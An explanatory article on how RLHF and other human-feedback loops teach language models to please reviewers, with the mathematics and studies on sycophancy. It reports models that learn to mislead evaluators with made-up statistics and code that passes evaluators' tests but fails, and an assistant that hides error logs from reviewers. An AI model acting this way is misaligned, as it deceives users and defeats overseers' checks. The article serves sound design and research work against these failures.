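# Designing human feedback loops so that AI systems do not learn to please their reviewers

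## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good short poem, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such preferences, use them to derive a rule that scores any answer, and then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

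The method comes late in a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and at that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by comparing two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with unrelated web text about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages of training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers usually teach the question-and-answer format with worked examples first, then use human judgement to shape what kind of answer the model gives.

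A reviewer here is anyone whose judgement of an output is recorded. This includes paid raters, outside experts, and users who rate the answers to their own requests.

### From an answer to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a shop's chatbot whether the warranty on a phone covers water damage. The model behind the chatbot has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The model samples its reply from these probabilities, so the same question can get a plain "no, but here is what a repair costs" one time and a long paragraph that never gets to the point another time. Training changes the policy by moving probability from some answers to others.

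A reviewer responds to an output in whatever form the interface allows, and Lambert describes several of these forms. Some interfaces show two answers side by side with a five-point scale between them, while others use an eight-point scale, which does not allow a tie. Many chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single answer. Image generators offer a few pictures and log the one the user picks. Training relies mostly on comparisons, partly because it is far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

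Little of a reviewer's judgement reaches the training data. In early work at Anthropic, raters had an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation, but the reward training used only which of two answers they preferred. The usual record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, without the reviewer's reason. It also doesn't establish that the preferred answer was correct, since both may have been wrong and one merely less so. A reviewer who misremembers the warranty and picks a confident, false "yes" leaves the same kind of record as a reviewer who checked the terms.

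Training needs a number to push up, the reward, and it needs that number for a great many new answers that no person will ever read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how reviewers would score an answer. They usually start from the language model itself, according to Lambert, and attach a small output layer that yields one number in place of words. To fit that number to the stored comparisons they use a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

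$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between them into a probability. If the reward model gives the plain "no" a 2 and the rambling paragraph a 1, the formula predicts that a reviewer will prefer the plain answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to about 95%, and equal rewards would give 50%. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a reward of 2 has no meaning on its own.

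Training adjusts the reward model's scores to lower the average penalty across the stored comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual choice. If the plain answer scores one point higher than the ramble, the penalty is 0.31 when the reviewer chose the plain answer and 1.31 when the reviewer chose the ramble. If reviewers split 73 to 27 in favor of the plain answer, a one-point gap fits best, whatever the merits of the two answers. The reward therefore measures how often reviewers would choose an answer over its rivals. It also puts every reviewer on one scale, so if half of them want brevity and half want detail, the two kinds of answer get equal scores, which hide the disagreement.

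With the reward model in place, the developer goes back to the policy. The policy produces answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the language model's internal weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake this can end in repeated phrases, sudden switches of language or plain nonsense that happens to score well. The standard brake is a second term in the quantity that training maximises:

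$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \parallel \text{reference})$$

The reference is usually the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. A small $\lambda$ means high optimisation pressure, so training pushes harder towards high reward. This pressure determines how far a bias in approval spreads.

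*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's.

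The changed model then answers the next user, and the loop repeats. Judgements become outdated because they concern an earlier model's answers. Lambert reports that developers want preferences on outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Firms that organise paid reviewers therefore deliver the data in batches, with a typical contract specifying weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Meta collected the preferences for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

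In a commercial product, the reward can combine many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals cover: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published description of intended behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers choose how much weight to give user approval relative to the other signals, and these weights shape the resulting model.

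Some rewards don't depend on human preferences. A program can check a mathematical result or test a piece of code, and the developer can reward a pass. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes these rewards from those learned from reviewers' judgements. A bias in a reward based on a program's check is best understood as a fault in the checker's specification. A reward model that favours whatever reviewers favour has no such fault, because it is trained to reproduce their preferences. Developers who want something else from it have to change the judgements it learns from or correct the reward afterwards.

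### Gate, evaluation and reward

The same judgement can serve different purposes. For example, a shop employee might read each of the chatbot's drafts before it goes to the customer, and reject one.

The rejection can act as a gate that keeps the draft from reaching the customer. This leaves the policy unchanged, so tomorrow's drafts are just as likely to contain the mistake. The rejection can also count towards an evaluation of the model. The manager sees that the employee rejected 30 of 500 drafts and decides whether to keep the system. Or it can feed a reward, which shapes what the model does more of. The rejected draft and the employee's rewrite form a preference pair, and training on many such pairs makes drafts like the rejected ones rarer.

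Reviewer errors do different amounts of harm in these three places. Suppose the employee tends to approve friendly drafts without checking the warranty terms. At the gate, some wrong replies reach customers. In the evaluation, the rejection rate comes out too low and the manager overestimates the system. In the reward, the error also affects the other two. The policy shifts towards friendly drafts, so the employee sees more of the drafts they tend to approve unchecked. The rejection rate then falls, which the manager would read as progress, while the replies get no better or even get worse.

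Reviewers can't see from the screen whether a click will be used for training, for evaluation or as a gate. Lambert points out that applications now collect preferences from users in everyday use, and that whether those preferences train future models or only compare existing ones depends on the application. OpenAI describes all three uses in its own process. Some safety evaluations are "blocking", meaning that a bad result can stop a launch, so they act as a gate on a whole model version rather than on one answer. For evaluation, the company runs A/B tests in which a small share of users gets the candidate version, and compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. For training, it added thumbs data to the reward for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

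### Other routes from approval to output

Reviewers' judgements can determine which outputs a system serves even if the team never retrains its model on them. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The system draws N candidate answers from an unchanged policy, a reward model trained on the judgements scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. If four candidates score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees only the first. The preferences the reward model learned from reviewers therefore affect what people read, and their influence increases as N grows.

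A developer can also fine-tune the model on the winning responses, usually after generating 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for this method, which builds the preference into the model's weights. Shapira and colleagues use both "rejection sampling" and "best-of-N" to mean selecting a response when the model answers. If a product is said to "use rejection sampling", it is worth finding out which is meant, because the effect of fine-tuning stays in the model, while the effect of selection alone ends when the selection is switched off.

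Saved corrections work through the prompt. When a user tells an assistant to stop hedging, for example, the assistant's memory stores the remark and the software adds it to the user's later conversations. In the notation above, the policy stays the same and *x* changes. This affects only that user, but it takes effect immediately and needs no training run. A stored request for shorter answers does no harm, but a stored false belief can, because the model sees it in every relevant prompt as part of what the user thinks. How much this matters in practice is unclear. OpenAI said that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy (affirming a user's view or wishes when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else) in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures.

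The slowest way for approval to become a training signal is through the choice of which version to ship. OpenAI describes testing many small training changes separately, combining them into one candidate, and then running evaluations and an A/B test on it. If a team keeps the versions that users like and drops the others, approval shapes the product from release to release, even if users' ratings are never part of the reward. These choices are infrequent compared with the scoring in a single training run, which covers batches of answers from start to finish. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. But a test used to pick a version can no longer serve as an independent check on that version. Lambert describes laboratories that improve their models step by step against a few favoured evaluations and keep others as true tests, without disclosing which are which.

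### The decisions a builder faces

Before making any choices, the builder needs some idea of what the particular system's reviewers reward besides quality, and how much training amplifies that bias. The builder then has to decide which judgements to use for training the policy and which to reserve for a held-out evaluation, whose questions, reviewers and results stay out of training.

The builder must also decide who judges the answers, whether reviewers compare answers or score them one at a time, and what they can check before deciding. Another choice is whether to ask for a judgment before or after the consequences of an answer are known. A customer may approve of an answer about a warranty when they first read it, then think differently once the repair bill arrives.

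If the system can send messages or edit files, its actions may affect the reviewer or the stored record of the review. The builder then has to prevent an action from influencing its own approval. Any bias that remains enters the reward, where a correction, such as a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, may remove some of it.

If a product has live users, its developers also have to decide whether to include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns in the reward, and how much weight to give them relative to the other signals. Before release, the developers need a test that can detect whether the model has learnt to please, using questions and reviewers that played no part in its training.

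## What reviewers reward besides quality

An honest, attentive reviewer can still approve a bad answer for at least four reasons. The answer may agree with something the user already believes. It may be so well argued or presented that it looks more reliable than it is. It may contain an error the reviewer can't see. Or it may predict a pleasant outcome that doesn't happen. Screening out careless reviewers won't remove these biases.

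### Agreement with the user's view

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 266 misconceptions to find out whether people and reward models favour answers that correct a user's false claim or answers that agree with it. One misconception is that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, when in fact sunlight outside the atmosphere looks white. An assistant could correct a user who claims this, or it could agree in a fluent paragraph about the sun's surface temperature.

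They began with choices that raters had already made: 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same:

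$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates the weight $\alpha_i$, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the reward model. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Each feature had a small effect, changing the probability of a choice by no more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer.

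For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 considered each one to be true. They then used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to score a sycophantic answer, a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right", and a correction with an explanation. The sycophantic answer scored higher than the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that the reward model favors agreement itself, because the sycophantic answer was a persuasive paragraph and the denial was a single sentence. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

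Crowdworkers then chose between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction, with five people judging each pair, for a total of 1,330 choices. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken belief themselves and were told not to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether an outsider can recognise a persuasive falsehood rather than whether users like hearing that they are right. The false answers were also not typical, because the researchers had told a model to deceive people, drawn 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

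Five assistants on the market at the time behaved as one would expect from a bias towards agreement. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

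Agreement is also often the right response, because a user who says something true should be told so. A dataset full of such users will show a preference for agreement that needs no correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this in three preference datasets by using a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

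| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers' preference for agreement is strong when the user is right and weak when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. The Chatbot Arena users show the opposite pattern. At higher stakes, the overall gap was larger among the users (16.3 points, up from 7.8) and smaller among the crowdworkers (2.9, down from 12.5). These differences are the best available hint that people judge differently when the question is their own, but the comparison is not a clean test because the datasets also differ in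 their questions and in the models that answered them. The labels also come from a language model, although it matched the majority verdict of human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They add that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

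### When users judge advice about themselves

People who ask about their own quarrels have something to lose from the answer, unlike crowdworkers who imagine having written a request. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how much affirmation such people are likely to get, then studied how they respond to it.

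For that measurement, the researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points rather than a ratio, since the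 human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a ratio there would be undefined.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, an increase of 25%. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where affirmation raised people's ratings of how right they were by 43% and 62% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other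 person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the affirming model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so "preferred" here means that one group's average ratings were higher than the other's. This is closer to a thumbs-up under a single answer than to the side-by-side comparisons that train most reward models. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being told off.

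Another problem with having users rate such advice is that it has already influenced them. Someone who has just been convinced by a reply that they were right will find little fault with it. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

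### Persuasive presentation and missed errors

Agreement with the user can't explain every wrong approval, because reviewers also approve wrong answers to questions on which the user has no opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens and whether training on approval makes it more frequent.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who knew Python for the second,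 and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

Each of the three training runs used a different reward. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on the votes of Chatbot Arena users. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

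| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. On the reading task with the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of items after training, worse than a coin toss. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs fooled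 evaluators far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Persuasive presentation can get a wrong answer accepted. On a reading question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both the untrained and the trained model defended the wrong answer. The untrained model argued in general terms, while the trained model fabricated statistics, including sums in the billions, which led the evaluator to accept its answer. Elsewhere, the untrained model revealed its error by contradicting itself, defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies less obvious.

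The programs show the harm from errors that reviewers can't see. In one case, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough for a reader to find the bug. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, which the trained model had become good at passing.

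These results come from paid evaluators working under time pressure and from small models of about seven billion parameters. The only user feedback was the Chatbot Arena votes used to build one of the rewards. But those votes led to the highest rate of approved errors in the experiment, and users who rate an answer in passing have less time and less reason to check it than these evaluators had.

### Work the reviewer doesn't see

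Wen's evaluators saw the whole output, but when an assistant runs commands, searches the web or edits files, the reviewer often sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically the effects of training on approval when reviewers have only this partial view.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one −4, and a failed one with a hidden error −5, because the user must also find out what went wrong. Half of all attempts succeed. The user is then better off with an assistant that leaves errors visible, since its average value is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, compared with (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 for one that hides them.

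The reviewer, though, sees only the log. When the log doesn't mention the package, the reviewer thinks it 90% likely that the assistant never tried to install it, which would be worth 0, and 10% likely that the assistant hid a failure, which would be worth −5. Such a log therefore appears to be worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, and hiding errors appears to be worth an average of (6 − 0.5)/2 = 2.75. Training on this reviewer's comparisons favours the assistant that hides its errors. The reviewer would have to think a hidden failure more than 80% likely before preferring a visible error to a log that doesn't mention the package.

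The general result follows from a simple identity. On average over everything a policy does,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If the policy that looks best to the reviewer is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. The reviewer must therefore overestimate the first policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. They call the reduction in underestimation overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. For instance, some installers print nothing when they succeed. A sceptical reviewer may take the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, and training then favours long logs that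 the reviewer would rather not read. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore replace one problem with the other.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer, that the reviewer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to what they believe happened, and that comparisons are unlimited. It covers both direct preference optimisation and training with a separate reward model. The paper's experiments used simulated reviewers, so they confirm the logic but don't show how often real raters or users reward hidden failures.

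### Pleasant forecasts

Reviewers can't check some answers when they rate them because the facts don't exist yet. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot on Monday when a replacement phone will arrive. "By Thursday" is more welcome than "probably in two or three weeks", and if the chatbot asks for a rating that day, the customer has no reason to mark the Thursday answer down. More time or better tools might have exposed the bug in Wen's program, but they wouldn't let a customer find out on Monday that the phone will be late.

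Advice often implies a forecast. A reply that tells a user there is no need to apologise implies that the friendship will survive, and the user rates the reply before finding out. Cheng's participants were in this position. The study recorded what they intended to do about their conflicts but didn't follow what happened to the relationships. Asking for the judgement later helps only if the reviewer learns the real outcome. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages a client's assets and falsely reports that they are growing. A client who relies on those reports would still approve a year later.

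### Mistakes that reviewers share

Teams that distrust single judgements usually collect several and take the majority. This amplifies whichever tendency most reviewers have, so it works when most of them are right. On the reading task, Wen's evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. If five people judged each answer independently at those rates, the majority would approve about 33% of wrong answers before training and 76% after.

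Reviewers' judgements aren't fully independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions affect their state when they judge, and that raters who share those conditions may all be biased in the same direction. Quality control that looks for disagreement between raters would then miss the bias.

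## How training enlarges a small bias in approval

If reviewers slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training can make a model agree far more often. Shapira and colleagues start with a given reward and derive how training on it changes the model's behaviour. They then work back to the patterns in reviewers' choices that produce such a reward. They study prompts from users who believe something false. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot, "My warranty covers water damage, so how do I claim?", when the warranty doesn't cover it. To keep the mathematics simple, we assume that every answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

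### What training does to the base model

Shapira and colleagues call the reference model the base policy and write the strength of the KL penalty as 1/β, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure. (Papers on DPO use β for the strength of the penalty itself, so a large β there means less pressure.) The policy that exactly maximises the average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

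The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by *Z*, the average weight over the base policy's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 5. An answer that the base policy would never give still has a probability of zero, so under this formula training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already have given.

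Now let *g* score some behaviour in an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. The average of *g* changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if the base policy's answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. Training then increases the behaviour, even if no one meant to reward it.

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the formula becomes easier to read. Let *p* be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, $m_1$ the average weight of those answers and $m_0$ the average weight of the corrections. Then

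$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement rises if agreeing answers have a larger average weight than correcting answers. When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the group with the larger average reward also has the larger average weight. Under weak pressure, agreement therefore rises or falls according to the sign of the reward gap, the average reward for agreeing with the false belief minus the average reward for correcting it.

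### From reviewers' choices to the reward gap

Only some comparisons bear on the gap. If both answers agree with the customer, or both correct the customer, the reviewer's choice doesn't indicate how agreement compares with correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, and define a bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}$$

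Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a preference probability equal the difference in reward. If the formula can reproduce the reviewers' preferences exactly, the bias statistic equals the reward gap.

This bias favors whatever the particular user believes, so it can favor agreement with users on opposite sides of the same question. For example, collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a political dispute would not remove it.

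Suppose, for illustration, that 62% of reviewers prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair. The reward gap is the log-odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Suppose also that the base model agrees with the customer's false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.49 and every correction scores 0. At a β of 2, the weight of an agreeing answer is $e^{0.98}$, or about 2.66, and the weight of a correction is 1. The average weight *Z* is 0.3 × 2.66 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.50. The trained model therefore agrees 0.3 × 2.66 / 1.50, or about 53%, of the time. At a β of 5, the weight of an agreeing answer is about 11.6, and the model agrees about 83% of the time.

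The reviewers' preference for agreement stayed at 62% throughout. The model agrees more often than that because the training objective doesn't limit agreement to the rate at which reviewers prefer it. If all agreeing responses earn the same reward, and all disagreeing responses earn the same reward as each other, each unit increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.63.

A figure of 62% is a little above the rates in the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment, though these figures include true claims.

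### When the base model is already sure

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula is largest when the base model agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, hardly drifts. The table shows the effect of the same reward gap, 0.49, on base models with different initial rates of agreement.

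| Agreement before training | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 56% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 10% | 57% |

At a β of 2, the model that starts at 1% gains less than two percentage points, while the one that starts at 30% gains 23. Stronger pressure removes the protection of a low starting rate. At a β of 10, even the model that began by correcting the customer 99 times in 100 agrees more than half the time.

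How the developer measures confidence also matters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each version favored its own answer over a rival before any user responded. They then objected to correct answers. When the objection gave no reason and named no alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training abandoned them more often than its base did, at every level of certainty. When the objection named an alternative, most of the versions with later training abandoned answers they were certain of about as often as answers they were unsure of.

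These results are consistent with the formula, because *p* is the rate of agreement when the prompt includes the user's belief or objection. A model can state a fact with high confidence when nobody disputes it and still agree with a user who does. High accuracy on plain questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist drift. To estimate *p*, a developer has to include the false belief in the prompt.

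### Why a majority for agreement doesn't settle the direction

In the 62% example, every mixed pair had the same odds. Real pairs vary, and a few lopsided ones can outweigh many close ones because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten is so crude that it beats a correction only once in a thousand comparisons, while the other nine still win 62% of the time. Reviewers then prefer agreement in about 56% of mixed pairs, but the bias statistic is negative, at 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × (−6.91) = −0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how large the majority for agreement is.

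Under very weak pressure, training reduces agreement, as a developer who measured this reward gap might expect. But even slight pressure removes the crude answers and leaves the appealing ones. With a base rate of 30%, agreement is back above its starting level once β passes about 0.13. At a β of 2 it reaches about 51%, almost as high as it would be if there had been no crude answers.

Rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change even more sharply. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 of 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the last one, a brilliantly written falsehood, scores 5. Corrections then score 0.95 higher on average. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls to 22% at a β of 0.5, then climbs to 93% at a β of 2. The weight of the falsehood grows as $e^{5\beta}$, and the weight of a correction only as $e^{\beta}$, so at a high enough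 β the model gives the falsehood almost every time.

The reversal can also favour truthful answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few corrections with very high rewards overtake a large group of agreeing answers with moderate rewards. In either case, a trial run at low pressure or an average reward gap can mislead a developer about the full run. To predict the effect of strong pressure, the developer has to look at the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

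### The same effect without retraining

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem. For each answer *y*, let *U* be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than *y*. If the system draws *N* candidates and serves the one with the highest reward, the average of *g* changes by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

An answer in the middle of the ranking has a *U* of 0.5, so *U*^(*N*−1) is 0.125 when *N* is 4 and about 0.00003 when *N* is 16. For an answer at the top, *U* is 1, so the result is 1 for any *N*. Best-of-N therefore increases whatever behaviour is most common among the top-scoring answers, much as training does when β grows.

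Suppose that every agreeing answer about the warranty scores higher than every correction. The system then serves a correction only if all *N* candidates are corrections, which happens with probability $0.7^N$. The customer sees an agreeing answer 51% of the time when *N* is 2, 76% when *N* is 4 and 99.7% when *N* is 16. Because only the ranking counts, these figures are the same for a reward gap of 0.49 and a gap of 0.01. In practice, the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the share of agreeing answers rises more slowly with *N*. The formula itself describes the selection exactly as long as no two candidates tie for first place.

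Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief or objection. They used public reward models to measure the reward gap on answers from one set of models, and found a positive gap on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-N on a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. As *N* grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on prompts with a negative gap. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so the test shows that a gap measured on some models' answers predicts how another model's sycophancy changes, but not that reviewers' bias caused the gap. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but this result comes from a single pair of models.

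### What the idealisations leave open

The results on training assume that the reward model learned from unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. Developers have limited data, their reward models can't represent every pattern of scores, and they often stop training before the optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations, and the reward hacking that can come with them, may change the predicted effects. The 53% and 83% in the worked example illustrate how the mechanism compounds a bias and are not forecasts for a real system.

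Even with unlimited data, the bias statistic and the reward gap can have opposite signs if reviewers' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula requires log-odds to add up, so if answer A beats B by a log-odds of 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. When reviewers have different tastes, their pooled log-odds need not add up this way. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the bias statistic is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07.

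They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge. If all the probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a bias statistic of 0.49 guarantees a positive reward gap as long as the reward model's predictions for those pairs are off by less than about 4.4 percentage points on average. That accuracy is hard to achieve with preferences as noisy as those of human reviewers. With larger errors, the gap may well still be positive, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

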